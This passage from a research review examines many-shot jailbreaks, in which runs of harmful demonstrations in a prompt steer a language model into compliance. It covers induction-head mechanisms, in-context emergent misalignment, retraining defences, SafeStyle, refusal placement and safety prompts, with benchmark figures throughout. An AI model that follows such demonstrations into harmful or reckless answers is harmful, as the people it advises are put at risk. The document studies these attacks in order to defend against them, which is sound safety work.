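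Demonstrations rarely repeat word for word, so literal copying wouldn't fully explain their effect. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar circuits also match text that is similar but not identical. If so, a test request that resembles one in an earlier demonstration would make a similar kind of answer more likely. They offer this as a possible mechanism for most in-context learning.

The evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text is strong for small models and weaker for large ones. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and found that these heads formed just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced this ability, which is evidence that the heads contribute to it. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and the paper calls it preliminary.

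Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for attention heads that copy wrong answers. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations of text classification. In the misleading prompts, the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so every vegetable might be labeled "sport". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, considerably more than the marginal loss that Min and colleagues reported across their tasks.

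The team then read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each layer. Up to a certain layer, correct and wrong demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct demonstrations and got worse with wrong ones. For GPT-J, the split usually came between layers 13 and 14. Skipping the layers after the sixteenth raised its average accuracy after wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only about 1.5 points after correct ones. The team calls this overthinking, because further processing makes the model's answer worse.

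Switching off only the attention heads in the late layers had nearly the same effect, so Halawi and colleagues looked there for the heads responsible. They found five that attended mostly to the labels of similar earlier items. For "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic", and make the wrong label "sport" more likely. Removing these five heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across 14 datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped. The team had chosen the five using a toy task, so the heads' effect on real tasks is good evidence that they copy labels across tasks.

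Something similar might happen with refusals. The model could recognize a harmful request in its earlier layers, and late heads could then copy the compliance in the demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations would then override a refusal without erasing what the model learned about harm. However, the experiment tested older models on classification, and removing the five heads left most of the accuracy gap in place.

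Copying explains some of Dai and Patel's results better than others. A harmful test request resembles the harmful demonstrations, so copying from those and ignoring the benign ones would produce OLMo's harmful-count pattern. The results for the rewritten benign questions are harder to explain by copying, because these questions were worded like harmful requests, yet the models responded to them differently. The matching would have to depend on something more abstract than wording, such as whether a request is harmful. Late layers may well contain such information, but nobody has identified heads that use it for matching.

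Llama's drop below its usual compliance rate is harder to explain by copying, because none of the sample answers was a refusal. The drop is easier to explain if the model treats harmless exchanges as evidence of an ordinary assistant. The two accounts can both be true, since a model might use copying heads to do something that looks from outside like weighing evidence.

### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

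If demonstrations are evidence about the assistant's character, they could influence far more than the behaviour they show. Researchers had already seen this in fine-tuning, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in prompts.

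The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model in preview, eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The question in such an example may be ordinary and only the answer is bad, so these aren't demonstrations of harmful compliance. The researchers then asked the model 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

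They presented the same bad answers either as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. Across ten sets of examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

The gap also appeared on 35 questions from which the team had removed anything close to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or acute vulnerability. After the finance demonstrations, 28.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% after the documents. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off sources of support and adapting by force, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

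The effect occurred only when the prompt contained bad behaviour and the model treated it as a pattern to continue. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers when they kept the question-and-answer format but labelled the pairs as negative examples. They also found none when they asked the model to carry on in the manner of safe advice, so neither the format nor the invitation to continue was enough to cause the effect.

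Whether the bad answers appeared as Gemini's own earlier turns or as a tool's output had little effect on Gemini. But when an instruction asked xAI's Grok 4.1 to continue the pattern, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned after finance advice in its own earlier turns, compared with less than 2% after the same advice from a tool. Merging both sources into one block of text would therefore remove a distinction that helps protect Grok 4.1.

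These results fit the idea that a model infers a character, in this case a reckless adviser, and not just a rule for one subject. But a model would produce much the same pattern if it took the prompt as an instruction to continue in the same way, without inferring a character. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between such explanations with their data.

The team found no such effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and no consistent effect in a group of smaller open models, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, two to eight finance examples worked best, and longer prompts led to more refusals. Anil and colleagues measured the opposite trend for harmful requests, where the effect grew steadily with more examples, so their power law predicts this kind of spread poorly.

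## Can training make a model resist its demonstrations?

Developers can't choose the demonstrations that other people put in a prompt, but they can train a model to respond to them differently. Two teams trained models on examples of the attack and got different results for the slope of the scaling law, which describes how fast additional demonstrations make a harmful answer more likely. Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged, so a long enough prompt would still succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery found that training flattened the slope and almost eliminated jailbreaks at the longest prompts they tested.

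### Training on short attacks

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training, which used supervised learning and reinforcement learning on general conversations. At several points during training, they measured the scaling law that relates the number of demonstrations to the probability of insulting and deceptive answers. As training progressed, these answers became less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but adding more raised their probability as quickly as before.

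Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model separates likely words from unlikely ones, which could raise the intercept even if the model has learned nothing new about harm. The team tested this by rescaling the model's probabilities. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it, so this effect can't be the main explanation.

They then added the attack to the training data. In the supervised version, the sample questions, the sample answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight kinds of prompt. The model learned to end all of them with a benign answer. The training prompts contained one to ten demonstrations, and the test prompts up to thirty. The intercept again rose, and the slope hardly changed.

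For the reinforcement learning version, Anil and colleagues took an ordinary mix of training prompts and replaced the part meant to teach harmlessness with attack prompts of up to ten demonstrations. The result was the same, even when they varied the share of attack prompts. They used a small model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, which they called Claude Instant in the April 2024 version of their paper and a smaller Claude 2.0 model in the later conference version.

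Demonstrations with benign answers, by contrast, stopped making a benign answer more likely after enough of the supervised training. The team's explanation is that the model had already learned what such answers look like, so the examples added nothing. Harmful demonstrations kept their influence while harmless ones lost it, which is the reverse of what a developer would want.

A higher intercept is still useful, because an attack fails in practice if it needs more demonstrations than the context window can hold. However, Anil and colleagues found that other jailbreak methods can lower the intercept again, so they doubted that this protection would last. They left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

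### Training on long attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing either 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers or 8 to 65 demonstrations of the assistant insulting the user. Each attack ended with an appropriate reply, either a refusal or a polite answer, and they trained the model only on that reply.

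The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation in half of the attacks and as text inside a single user message in the other half. The researchers also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's manner, and some number-continuation tasks to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

They tested a second defence, which they call input sanitization. The company that hosts a model can strip the special markers between turns out of anything a user submits. Without them, a pasted dialogue reaches the model as plain text and doesn't look like the model's own earlier replies.

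The team gave each version of the model 100 attack prompts from each of four test sets. Each prompt had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set, where each had 28. The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Original model | Original model, markers removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
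| Harmful answers, collection used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful answers, second collection | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, third collection | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave figures within three percentage points of these in every case but one. The exception was the original model's replies to insult prompts without markers, where GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% as appropriate and Claude rated 27%.

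Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, including two that the model had not seen in training. It also helped against short attacks. With four insulting demonstrations, both judges found 58% of the original model's replies appropriate and 98% of the fine-tuned model's.

Removing the markers was enough to stop nearly all the harmful answers, but most replies to the insult prompts were still inappropriate according to both judges. It also left the slope for insults unchanged at −0.013. (The slopes here give the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood with each doubling of the number of demonstrations.)

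Almost all replies were already judged appropriate, so combining the two defences could hardly improve that result. But the negative log-likelihoods showed that, in three of the four sets, the fixed harmful answers were less likely at the longest prompts with both defences than with either alone.

Marker removal may work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted partly because it couldn't recognize the unmarked text as a dialogue. When Anil and colleagues changed the dialogue format on Claude 2.0, the intercept moved but the slope stayed about the same. Marker removal also works only if whoever hosts the model does it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it still works when someone else runs an open-weight model, although that person could undo it with further training.

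### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and tested on attacks with up to 48, so they never tested attacks longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to thirty, so most of their test range was longer than the training attacks. If training protects a model only at roughly the lengths used in training, the two results are compatible.

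But length is probably not the whole explanation. Anil and colleagues report a nearly unchanged slope across a range that includes the trained lengths. If their model had learned to resist up to ten demonstrations, the curve should have stayed flat up to ten and fallen only after that.

Ackerman and Panickssery believe the important difference was that half of their attacks appeared as text in a user message. Without those examples, they say, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. Seeing the same attack in several formats may have taught the model to recognize a run of harmful answers, however it is presented.

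The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the study with the better result used less than a thirtieth of the text. Its 4,000 examples, at no more than 8,192 tokens each, come to at most 33 million tokens. The supervised run in Anil and colleagues' paper reached about 1.07 billion, according to the paper's plots.

The two teams also used different models. Anil and colleagues had found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learn faster from their prompts, but no published test has repeated Ackerman and Panickssery's training on a large model. Ackerman and Panickssery used a model that had finished its safety training, while Anil and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment used one at an earlier stage.

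Both teams used negative log-likelihood, but Anil and colleagues added it up over the whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. This is unlikely to matter for the slope. For an answer of *L* tokens,

log(total / *L*) = log(total) − log *L*

so if all the answers have the same length, averaging moves the whole line down by a constant and leaves its slope unchanged. Answers of different lengths would complicate this, but probably not enough to make a steep line flat.

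A more important difference is that Ackerman and Panickssery also had judges read the model's replies, while Anil and colleagues based their conclusions about the retrained models on the probabilities of fixed harmful answers. Their plots for harmful demonstrations show negative log-likelihoods of roughly 250 to 330, so those exact answers remained extremely improbable throughout. Their retrained models might also have refused nearly everything after thirty demonstrations. The disagreement between the two studies may therefore be more about how a trained model would respond to a much longer prompt than about how it responds at these lengths.

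### Longer prompts are still untested

Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts only up to 8,192 tokens, which is short by current standards. Within that limit, adding harmful demonstrations made their fine-tuned model slightly less likely to give the harmful answer on three of the four test sets, with positive slopes between 0.001 and 0.010. The model may have learned to treat a long series of harmful answers as a sign of an attack.

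On the remaining set, made from the same collection as the training data, the slope was still negative (−0.011). The researchers used this to estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which would mean the training delays the attack on this set but doesn't stop it.

They argue that the slopes probably wouldn't change with more demonstrations, because Anil and colleagues saw no change up to hundreds of them. But the models in those long tests had no special training against the attack, and a model that has learned to resist 8 to 65 demonstrations could behave quite differently at 500. A smaller slope and a higher floor *K* can also look the same when a straight line is fitted to a short range, but they lead to different forecasts for long prompts.

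The missing test is to run the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 256 demonstrations. This looks feasible, since *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* includes results for the original model at those lengths.

### Side effects of the training

A model that refuses everything would pass these attack tests, so Ackerman and Panickssery also tested for over-refusal. They used 200 requests from OR-Bench that the model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that sound harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

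To test harmless in-context learning, researchers showed the model sequences of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned and original models did equally well. This is reassuring, but the task is narrow, and the training data had also included number sequences. The result doesn't show whether the model still copies the tone, length or layout of harmless sample answers, which is what many developers use demonstrations for.

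On MT-Bench, the two-turn conversation test, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, and the second-turn score fell from 7.45 to 7.12. Neither drop was significant.

Comparing the two models' replies side by side did reveal a change. The judges tended to prefer the fine-tuned model's refusals, which explained what was wrong with the particular request and often offered other help, but they preferred the original model in ordinary conversations. On a varied set of real chats, Claude chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's figures were similar.

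The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less in these chats. When the judges rated replies to the real chats one at a time, Claude rated 88% of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate and 93% of the original's, while GPT-4 Turbo rated 69% and 78% appropriate. Neither difference was significant, so the change may be more in style than in safety. It probably comes from the ordinary conversations in the training set, because the model learned from their answers too. The researchers expect a larger and more varied training set to reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

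Researchers also tried to protect the model by adding vectors to its internal activations, to help it tell its own text from the user's. Weak vectors had no effect on the attack, and strong ones also disrupted normal learning from the prompt. In another version of the fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to predict the harmful sample answers as well as the final refusal. This greatly reduced how quickly the attack strengthened as sample answers were added, but they abandoned it because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour.

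### SafeStyle and the style of safety examples

The training methods above target demonstrations of harmful compliance. Fine-tuning on harmless examples in one style can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests in that style. SafeStyle, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, addresses this weakness by adding 50 safety examples, rewritten in the same style, to the fine-tuning data. For example, a model that learns from 10,000 requests for poems also sees 50 harmful requests for poems with safe replies.

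The researchers chose the style and number of safety examples by experiment. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on lists, safety examples in other styles also lowered the attack success rate. When they fine-tuned it on poems, only safety examples about poems fully preserved its refusals. More than 50 examples lowered the rate further, but the model's ordinary answers in the style got worse.

Real training sets mix many styles, so GPT-4o first identifies the style phrases in the data. The team then samples ten common word pairs from those phrases, and GPT-4o adds one or more of the pairs to each safety example.

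Xiao and colleagues compared SafeStyle with five other defences:

- adding safety examples in their original wording
- adding safety examples paraphrased to resemble the fine-tuning data
- adding a safety instruction to the prompt when people use the model, but not during training
- freezing the layers of the model that seem most important for safety
- limiting how far training can change the first few tokens of a reply

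The experiments covered three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, in each of six styles. With SafeStyle, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was lower than the original model's in all 18 combinations. SafeStyle also did better than the other defences in nearly all of them. One exception was Gemma fine-tuned on code, where the safety instruction lowered the rate by 4.0 percentage points and SafeStyle lowered it by 3.0.

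The largest falls were in Shakespearean English, at 50.5 percentage points for Qwen and 34.0 for Llama. These falls were unusually large because the original models often answered harmful requests in this style, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the other five styles, the falls ranged from 0.6 to 14.1 points, and the main benefit was preventing the increases that fine-tuning would otherwise have caused.

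The effect of the matching style depends on the data. The table shows the change in Llama's attack success rate, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on poems and on Dolly-15K, a real training set with varied instructions.

| Safety examples added | Poems | Dolly-15K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +39.4 | +41.6 |
| Original wording | +16.6 | −3.7 |
| Matching style (SafeStyle) | −1.5 | −4.5 |

When the training data was poems, ordinary safety examples removed only part of the increase, and matching their style to the poems removed the rest. With Dolly-15K, ordinary safety examples removed almost all of the increase. Matching the style may help little when a developer's training data is varied, but it could help a lot when the model is trained to write in a single format.

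SafeStyle usually did little harm to quality, but sometimes the loss was larger. For example, fine-tuning Qwen on Shakespearean English raised its win rate against GPT-4o's answers by 12.2 points without a defence, but by only 6.5 points with SafeStyle.

SafeStyle protects against a style that a model learned during fine-tuning. Its tests put no demonstrations in the prompt, so they don't show whether it also protects against a style set by sample answers. SafeStyle might help there if the model treats a familiar format as a sign that a request is harmless in both cases. A test of this would give a SafeStyle model demonstrations in its training style, followed by harmful requests.

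### Training methods tested in 2026

Recent work on training against harmful demonstrations is sparse, and no 2026 study seems to have repeated the slope measurement before and after such training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* provides the closest evidence. It mainly studies a defence that works through the prompt, but for comparison it also tests MTSA and MUSE, two training methods meant to make models safer in conversations with several turns.

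These are the attack success rates on HarmBench requests after harmful demonstrations:

| Model | No added defence | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Both methods cut the rate by more than half, but many attacks still succeeded. MUSE also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9% to 28%. Both methods lowered Llama's score on grade-school arithmetic by two to three points.

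Ackerman and Panickssery report much better protection with less over-refusal, perhaps because they trained directly on long attacks. But the studies used different test requests and judges, and researchers with a competing defence ran the MTSA and MUSE tests. It is also unclear how many demonstrations were used for the table's results. The paper gives the number as 32, but elsewhere it reports that Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number increased from 32 to 256.

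*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model to refuse a disguised harmful request in the same way it already refuses the plain version. The training used 100 harmful requests paired with reworded versions, and the tests used 100 others. In principle, a developer could use the same method to train a model to answer a request after harmful demonstrations as it would without them, but this experiment included no demonstrations, so that use is untested.

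Some newer models may resist harmful demonstrations without extra training of this kind. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on received 100 sample exchanges with harmful medical answers written as its own earlier turns. None of the 194 answers it then gave to new medical questions was harmful.

However, the model had answered 240 questions when all the sample answers were correct. With harmful samples, it more often ran out of tokens while still reasoning and never replied. That is safer than harmful advice, but it isn't a normal refusal, and a larger token budget might have led to either. The experiment covered one model and one subject, and it doesn't show which part of the model's training made it resistant. The stage of training may matter too, since Dai and Patel identify preference optimization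 as the critical stage for preventing harmless demonstrations from making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

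## Do safe examples, warnings and system prompts help?

Most companies that build on a language model can't retrain it, but they can add sample refusals, a written warning or a safety instruction to their part of the prompt. Each of these has helped in published tests. Against a long series of harmful demonstrations, however, refusals at the start of the prompt do little, while text placed after the series has worked much better.

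### Refusals before the user's message

Wei and colleagues proposed an in-context defence alongside their attack. It puts one or two demonstrations, each a harmful request followed by a refusal, before every user's message. The developer makes these by giving a safety-trained model a few plainly worded harmful requests and keeping its replies, and can use the same demonstrations for every user.

The first tests used two attacks that contain no demonstrations. One adds a string of characters, optimized on other models, to the end of the request. The other uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly. For comparison, the team tested a short safety reminder in the system prompt. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench requests.

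| Attack and model | No defence | Written reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string, Vicuna-7B | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Optimized string, Llama-2-7B | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized string, Qwen-7B | 35% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Optimized string, GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting, Vicuna-7B | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| Rewriting, Llama-2-7B | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
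| Rewriting, Qwen-7B | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| Rewriting, GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Two sample refusals did at least as well as the reminder in every row, and usually much better. They helped less when the attacker could optimize the string against the model with the refusals already in its prompt. The attack's average success rate on the three open models then fell only from 65% to 40%.

The defence did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. With two refusals in the prompt, Vicuna's score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 6.68 to 6.59, GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24, and running time increased by no more than 2%. But ordinary tasks rarely give a model reason to refuse, so these scores are weak evidence about over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from showing a model refusals.

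Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why so few refusals are enough. Their theorem about harmful demonstrations has a counterpart for refusals, in which *k* of them bring the model's expected harmfulness within *ε* of the safe generator's if

*k* ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − *λ*)) + ln(1/*ε*)) / *Δ*

The bound for a defense is the same as the bound for an attack, except that ln(1/(1 − *λ*)) replaces ln(1/*λ*), where *λ* is the weight of the harmful generator. With invented values of *λ* = 0.001, *ε* = 0.01 and *Δ* = 2, an attacker needs seven demonstrations and a defender needs three.

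The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it doesn't cover the case that matters, in which an attack has already made the harmful generator more influential. If *λ* is only 0.001, a plain harmful request with no demonstrations gives a result within 0.001 of the safe generator's, so the defender doesn't need any refusals.

### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

Wei and colleagues did test that case on Vicuna-7B, by putting their refusals first and an attacker's harmful demonstrations after them.

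| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

By rough interpolation, about six harmful demonstrations would reach 56% without a defence, so adding the two refusals had about the same effect as removing four of the ten harmful demonstrations. With five harmful demonstrations, adding the refusals had about the same effect as removing one.

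Anil and colleagues tried the defence against a much longer attack, a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations followed by a request from their deception category. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence and still succeeded 54% with refusal demonstrations at the front of the prompt.

Another defense, the Cautionary Warning Defense, adds a written warning against being jailbroken before and after the incoming prompt. It cut the attack success rate to 2%, and the trend was similar for shorter attacks.

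The drop to 2% is large, but the published figures cover one category of request and apparently one model, Claude 2.0, the paper's default. The classifier also counted any refusal as a failed attack, so a warning that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well. Anil and colleagues left it to future work to measure whether the warning makes the model less useful for ordinary requests.

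### Why did the warning do better?

The experiment doesn't explain the difference, so what follows is interpretation. One possibility is that the refusals were simply outnumbered. If every refusal counts as much against the harmful pattern as a harmful demonstration counts for it, extending Wei and colleagues' theory to a mixed prompt gives

log odds of the harmful pattern = ln(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)) + *Δ* · (*h* − *s*)

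with *h* harmful demonstrations and *s* refusals. Each refusal then cancels one harmful demonstration. A handful of them would make a visible difference against five or ten but hardly any against 205.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* provides some evidence that the effect of harmful demonstrations accumulates in this way. The researchers put between one and sixteen harmful demonstrations before a single harmful question and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each increase in the number of demonstrations moved that state further from where harmful prompts usually lie and closer to where harmless ones do. Their plot of these states doesn't include example refusals, so it doesn't show how many would move the state back.

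A warning may work differently from an added example because it can describe all 205 examples at once, and so change how the model uses them. Liu and colleagues' experiment with reckless advice fits this idea, since Gemini stopped imitating the bad answers when the prompt labelled them as negative examples.

Position could be a simpler explanation. The refusals came only at the front, separated from the final request by the whole attack, whereas part of the warning came after the attack, right before the model's reply. Dai and Patel found that nearby demonstrations have more influence, and a late warning could benefit in the same way. The comparison changed both the kind of text and its position, so it can't separate their effects.

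Later work suggests that much of the difference depends on where the refusal example is placed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests one fixed refusal example against harmful examples, placing it in three different positions in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Position of the refusal demonstration | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
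| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful demonstrations | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Ten refusals at the beginning, which is the original in-context defence with more examples, still left the attack success rate on HarmBench at 55.0%, so a single refusal at the end was far more effective. The single refusal also reduced the rate in Qwen2.5-7B, from 39.5% to 3.5%, and in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack had succeeded only about 10% of the time without it.

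Warnings at the start of a prompt seem to have the same weakness as refusals placed there. According to *PANDAS* (2025), a study of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a safety reminder in the system prompt works when the attack contains few demonstrations but loses effect as their number grows. Nobody seems to have tested the same warning and the same refusals in each position on one model, which would be the most useful comparison.

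The figures for the late refusal need independent confirmation. It reduced the success rate of two other attacks, which escalate over several turns, to exactly 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, and results that uniform are unusual. The paper's explanation also has a gap. In its formula, the refusal shifts the internal representation of the harmful request, but these models read from left to right, so later text can only affect what they compute afterwards, not how they processed the request.

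Over-refusal barely changed in the tests reported. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. With this defence, the prompt ends with a question that already has an answer, so a model might lose track of what the user asked. Llama evidently didn't, since its score on grade-school arithmetic fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it, and left that for future work.

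### Prompts that state a role and prompts that state a task

A product's prompt usually combines instructions with demonstrations. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether demonstrations strengthen or weaken a safety instruction. It compares a role prompt, which begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", with a task prompt, which begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both then tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

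Each prompt included three added example exchanges. These were either all harmless, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer, or all refusals of harmful requests. The researchers labeled the refusals "FS-Harmful", which is easy to misread, because none of the study's examples showed compliance with a harmful request.

The main results cover four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, which was tested both with and without its reasoning mode. The researchers combined each of 520 AdvBench requests with each of six well-known jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks asked the model to play a character without rules, and others put the request into a poem or told the model not to refuse. None used harmful demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well either prompt would work against a many-shot attack.

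Without demonstrations, the role prompt raised the share of answers that a judge model labelled safe by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the task prompt raised it by 13.2. These averages exclude the reasoning mode. The next table shows how adding demonstrations affected the share labelled safe.

| Model | Role prompt alone | With harmless exchanges | With refusals | Task prompt alone | With harmless exchanges | With refusals |
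|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations have opposite effects on safety with the role prompt and the task prompt. They report that harmless exchanges raised safety by an average of 2.0 points with the role prompt but lowered it by 6.6 points with the task prompt, where the largest drop was 21.2 points, for Qwen-7B. They give the largest gain with the role prompt as 4.5% in the abstract but 4.3% in the introduction and conclusion. In the results, both figures are percentage-point gains, 4.5 for Qwen-7B with sample refusals and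 4.3 for Pangu with harmless exchanges.

The averages are a bigger problem, because they don't cover the same models. The −6.6 includes the reasoning mode and the +2.0 leaves it out. Even without the reasoning mode, the table gives +1.4, not +2.0. (The three models that improved average +2.0, which may be where the number comes from.) These are the average changes when both prompts cover the same rows:

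| Rows included | Role prompt, harmless exchanges | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, harmless exchanges | Task prompt, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four without reasoning | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| All five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

The claim that demonstrations strengthen a role prompt is therefore weakly supported. Across the study's four benchmarks, the average change with the role prompt was −0.6 points when the demonstrations were harmless exchanges and −0.9 when they were refusals. With the task prompt, the changes were −3.0 and −4.0 respectively, about half the average losses on AdvBench alone.

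Harmless exchanges made Qwen3-8B safer with the task prompt on both AdvBench (+4.7 points) and HarmBench (+8.4 points), although the paper describes their effect with that prompt as consistently negative.

When demonstrations were present, the role prompt gave a higher safety rate than the task prompt in all ten comparisons on AdvBench, often by more than ten points. But the study used only one wording of each prompt, and the two differ in more than whether they name a role or a task. For instance, the role prompt also includes an instruction to prioritize user safety. The study would have needed to test several wordings of each prompt to show that the role itself made the difference.

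### Reasoning modes

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B was less safe under every condition in the study. Without a safety prompt, its safety rate under attack was 52.0%, compared with 75.6% when reasoning was off. The role prompt raised it to 90.8%, a larger gain than for any other model, but every set of demonstrations then lowered it. Three example refusals reduced the rate by 13.2 points with the role prompt and 15.9 with the task prompt.

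Pangu's reasoning version was also less safe than the ordinary one, giving safe answers to 75.0% of plain harmful requests compared with 99.8%. The paper has no results for the reasoning version with both a safety prompt and demonstrations, so the finding that demonstrations harm reasoning models comes from Qwen3-8B alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives the attack another chance to persuade the model, but they didn't examine the reasoning to check. Their finding contrasts with OpenAI's arithmetic experiment, in which longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to many-shot prompts. The two studies used different models and attacks, and OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning within a model instead of switching it on or off. Neither study is enough to conclude that reasoning in general helps or hurts.

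### Does the mathematics explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues say their results confirm a formal argument, which has one part for each prompt. For the role prompt, they use Bayes' theorem to argue that a safe assistant is more likely than an unsafe one to give safe sample answers, so including such answers should raise the probability the model assigns to being a safe assistant.

This derivation works for refusals but not for harmless exchanges, because an unsafe assistant would answer those in the same way. It also doesn't depend on the role prompt, so by the same reasoning refusals should strengthen a task prompt. In the experiment, they weakened it in four of five rows.

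For the task prompt, the argument concerns attention weights. Each token *i* has a score *sᵢ*, and the instruction's share of the total attention is

(sum of e^*sᵢ* over the instruction) / (sum of e^*sᵢ* over the whole prompt)

If the attention scores stay the same, adding demonstrations increases the denominator but not the numerator, so the instruction's share of attention falls. But a role prompt's share would fall for the same reason, since it is also a string of tokens at the start of the context. A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily mean that the model follows the instruction less.

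The paper tries to distinguish the two cases by position. It argues that a role description benefits from coming first, while demonstrations push a task instruction towards the middle, where models retrieve information less reliably. But by the paper's own definition, the system prompt comes before the demonstrations in both cases, so the task instruction is in the same favourable position as the role description.

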